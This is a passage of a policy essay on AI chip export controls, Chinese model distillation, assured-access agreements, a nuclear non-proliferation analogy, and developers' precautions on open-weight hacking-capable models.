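These figures assume that compute is the only bottleneck and that China's supply afterwards grows as fast as it would have anyway. They also show why the rule affects companies so differently. Moonshot prefers to rent compute from overseas providers, and an insider told The Business Times that losing them all could extend the usual six months between its major releases to twelve or more. Kimi K4 might then slip to mid-2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Alibaba is similarly exposed, while other Chinese developers already train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

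So far, most of these delays are forecasts from anonymous sources. The rule also can't explain much of the delay to Zhipu's planned November release, which was due soon after the rule took effect. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing base, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, the design has already made up for some of the missing compute.

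The longer record is also mixed. Four years of chip controls didn't stop Chinese developers from getting much closer to the frontier. But they might have got closer still with more chips, and they relied on gaps in the controls that Washington is now trying to close.

### What the controls provoke

Chip controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, even though they are worse than Nvidia's. Moonshot avoided training on domestic processors while it could rent Nvidia's, but it now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that China was "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". This ambition predates the controls, since China set up a national chip fund in 2014, but the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

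Those chipmakers can't yet replace what China has lost. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. David Feith, who argues for strict controls, cites an estimate of 1–2% of American output for 2026. Huawei's output may still be growing quickly, even if Nvidia's is growing faster. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

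A shortage of chips has also pushed Chinese developers to use the ones they have more efficiently. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, describes a focus on efficient computation, including lower numerical precision where speed matters more. When developers publish the results, anyone with few chips can benefit, so restrictions aimed at China may have made models easier to build elsewhere.

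The November rule affects countries that the US government isn't trying to hold back. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because smugglers might divert them to China. American-owned companies there are exempt if they report on their chips. A Malaysian ministry may therefore find it easier to rent computing power from an American cloud company than to equip a local one, which would leave it dependent in the way that sovereign AI projects try to avoid.

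Congress may go further. In early December it was considering adding several chip bills to its annual defence act, according to NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) and Lau and colleagues. Under one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could never again buy the most advanced American chips or use them remotely.

### Measures against distillation

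CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as one way Chinese companies make up for the chips they can't buy. A developer can try to stop others from distilling its model by looking for suspicious traffic patterns, closing accounts, checking customers' identities and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 200 billion tokens, about 1.3% of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. That is far too little to replace pre-training but plenty for post-training. Chan told VOA that blocking distillation should therefore affect updates to existing models sooner, while a compute shortage should do more to delay the next generation.

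Individual accusations are harder to judge. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot in July of using Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture. Fable was publicly available for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3, so it can't have contributed to much more than the last stage of training. Moonshot may have used older Claude models for longer.

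The law has moved more slowly than the companies. In September, three American security agencies warned that China was trying to steal the secrets of US AI models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In October, members of both parties proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A tougher bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, had still not passed by mid-November. Hansen (2026) urged Congress to adopt it and to put the Chinese laboratories involved on a trade blacklist, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee was still only recommending penalties. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

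Blacklisting Zhipu did not stop it from later building the models that worry US officials. Safeguards inside the American products seem to have had more effect, although the evidence is one insider's account of one delayed model.

These safeguards also make access harder for honest users. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former British official on whether middle powers should build models, reports that to prevent distillation, Anthropic has cracked down on educational accounts and now requires stricter checks on research organisations and start-ups. Nobody can block distillation from a model whose weights are public, so a developer that loses access to Claude can still distil Kimi K3.1 Pro. Safeguards on closed models therefore can't keep it far behind the best open model.

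### Would reliable access weaken the motive?

CNAS advises Washington to ease other governments' fear of being cut off by making access to American AI "more predictable, transparent, and reliable". An assured-access agreement would commit Washington to this. It could specify which models an ally may use, on what grounds Washington may suspend access and how much notice it must give.

Such an agreement could change a government's decision without removing all risk. In the earlier example of a $500 billion project, a lasting cut-off would cost $5 trillion, and building paid only if the chance of losing access was above 8%. If an agreement reduced that chance from 20% to 5%, the expected benefit of building would fall from $1.1 trillion to $350 billion, which is less than the project's cost, so buying would be better.

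But the ally has to believe the promise, and the more useful frontier models become, the more leverage Washington gains by withholding them. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. The banks welcomed the news, but it also showed that Washington could decide who got access. A broad promise would also be risky for Washington, because it would cover future models before anyone knew how dangerous they were.

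No government is known to have given up a national model in return for access. The closest test is the United Arab Emirates, which has sided with Washington and attracted a huge data centre for OpenAI, yet is one of the two biggest spenders on sovereign AI. Good relations evidently don't remove every motive to build a national model, especially when a government also wants prestige or an industry of its own.

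*Against Comparative Advantage* gives the older example of South Korea, which the World Bank advised in 1969 to make machinery instead of steel. The American export bank then refused to lend to a new Korean steelworks. South Korea built it anyway, and by 1981 the World Bank was calling the company the world's most efficient steel producer. The example shows that a government may keep building after experts have told it to buy, though it doesn't show that national AI models will succeed, since many subsidised industries have failed.

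Shared compute can satisfy a university or ministry that mainly wants somewhere to run models, but it may also give that institution the means to train one. Joint laboratories reduce the number of separate projects but make the remaining one stronger. *Against Comparative Advantage* proposes a network of national laboratories that would improve on the best open models and serve as a fallback if American access failed. The network could make its members less anxious, but it would add another developer that publishes weights.

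In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a more restrictive arrangement, in which the United States and its allies train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. Members would get a share in the result instead of building competing models. But the United States already has several leading developers, and it would have to give allies a say in decisions it can now make alone.

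### The nuclear bargain

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them. His warning was partly about what would happen if governments did nothing, but they acted. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build a bomb and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Many also had security guarantees from the United States through separate alliances.

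The high forecasts also took a country's ability to build a bomb as a sign that it would build one. Forecasts about AI could repeat this mistake. Governments in 67 countries have backed sovereign AI projects, but the CNAS index lists only 21 models trained from scratch. However, a country can have a capable model without building it, so any forecast that counted only the builders would have underestimated how many countries would have one.

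Belfield proposes a similar bargain with chips as the reward. A country could import the most advanced chips only if it regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard and let an international agency check. Chips are a better reward than subscriptions because the supplier can't switch them off as easily once installed. They are also easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each type of equipment on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59.

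Inspectors could detect a large training run by its electricity use and its thousands of chips. Belfield also describes a proposal to send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip is too slow to answer, it may be busy with a secret training run. Nvidia already has software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but Reuters reports that the company has opposed a bill that would make such location checks compulsory.

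It is much harder to verify that a country has given up a finished model than that it has given up uranium. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant, and a country that hands it over no longer has it. But a country could hand over a model's weights and keep a copy, which could fit on a few disks, and no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. Running or adapting a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, and those chips can do ordinary work at other times.

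A treaty could therefore limit new frontier training but not the use of models that are already public. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be less useful if developers learned to train frontier models with much less compute or on scattered machines. Developers have made some progress on both.

The nuclear record also shows that states can break their promises. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up its Soviet weapons in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders, and Russia has since invaded it. A government deciding whether to trust an American promise of access to frontier AI will know this.

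### When developers hold something back

Moonshot reports that removing cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro doubled its failure rate on an internal exploit test, but the model still scored 81%, down from 90.5%. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model came within a few points of Anthropic's restricted model on an important hacking benchmark.

A model that is good at software can probably produce many attacks without being trained on examples, so removing the examples from its training data helps only a little. Users can also train some of the missing skill back in. The House committee reports that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open model would cost a few thousand dollars in compute. Moonshot's result comes from its own test, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the unrestricted version.

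Other Chinese developers have tried different precautions. Ding and Anderson report that before Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This may be more useful than removing data, because once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't undo the repair by changing the model.

In November 2026 Zhipu and the safety organisation Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that should trigger extra precautions before a developer reaches the red ones. Under the framework, developers should judge a release by where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope. The yellow lines should be stricter for open models, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them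 after release.

The framework is voluntary, and its co-author has a commercial interest in continuing to publish. It also states that it does not resolve every conflict between openness and safety. It would be more convincing if Zhipu withheld a model for crossing one of the framework's lines, even though customers wanted it, and GLM-5.5 could be an early test.

### Has Beijing limited releases?

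Beijing has considered limits and drafted rules, but as of early December 2026 it is not known to have blocked the release of any leading open model. The talks that The Straits Times reported in July also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The commerce ministry's October draft covers 23 AI technologies. According to Ding and Anderson, it would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure and could restrict the deployment abroad of models that China considers "world-leading".

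*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft covers the transfer of the technology itself, such as putting a model on servers abroad, so foreigners could still use any Chinese model over the internet. By contrast, the American order of June 2026 treated the use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese draft is better suited to controlling weights and lets Chinese companies keep earning money from foreign customers.

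Days after the draft appeared, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish and license their models abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. The same account said companies could continue with their commercial plans (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The ministry says it will approve most open-source releases as soon as companies report them, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. Moonshot then published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

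For now, China's registration system generally lets releases through. But once companies have to register, officials know about a release in advance and have a clear chance to refuse it. Webster notes that Chinese regulations have long required "equal emphasis on development and security", so a serious attack using a Chinese model could quickly shift the balance towards security.

### What is a delay worth?

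Supporters of controls can accept that followers will catch up and still argue for slowing them down. Hansen argues that stopping distillation would give the United States time to develop its models safely. For hacking, the benefit of delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix before attackers get the model.

The next table uses illustrative rates, with a large software company repairing 10% of its remaining flaws each month and a small hospital repairing 2%. It leaves out new flaws.

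| Delay before attackers get the model | Flaws left at the software company | Flaws left at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 73% | 94% |
| 6 months | 53% | 89% |
| 12 months | 28% | 78% |

A six-month delay helps the company a lot but barely helps the hospital, so a policy that also helped the hospital repair its systems faster could do more good than another few months of delay. If nobody repairs anything, the delay only postpones the attacks, which has some value but gives no lasting protection.

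The delay may also be shorter than planned. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, it expected similar models to be widely available within 18 months. According to the House committee, an American developer had found by September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos, so the head start on that skill lasted five months. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an AI hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

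Five months was enough for Glasswing's partners to repair some widely used software. Replacing old hospital equipment would take longer, and even a year might be too short to develop and stockpile new vaccines against biological weapons. But each extra month matters most for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill so many people.

A longer American lead would not necessarily make AI safer. Companies could use the extra time to test their models more carefully, or to build stronger ones sooner with chips that Chinese customers can no longer rent. Mint reports that Southeast Asian data centres are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Chip controls mainly change who is ahead unless the leading companies agree to use the extra time for safety.

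### The people who have to wait

A delay also keeps useful tools from people who would never misuse them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists benefits of open weights, such as letting users control their own data and letting security teams inspect and adapt their tools. Someone who can't afford a closed model, or isn't allowed to use one, loses more from a delay than a large American company does.

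The greater worry is that if a few companies and one or two governments control the best models, they can decide which countries' banks get protection and on what terms. Belfield thinks a joint allied project would be more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to large companies or single states. That may be right for the allies who take part, but India or Brazil could still be left out, with no more say than before.

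This is a strong objection to broad, indefinite controls, but a weaker one to a short delay for a specific dangerous skill, especially since most of the benefits the framework lists don't require a model that can break into banks. Even during a short delay, the people who have to wait need some of the benefit. A developer that restricts a hacking model could offer to scan the software of foreign hospitals and tax offices, as Glasswing's partners scan their own, without giving them the model.
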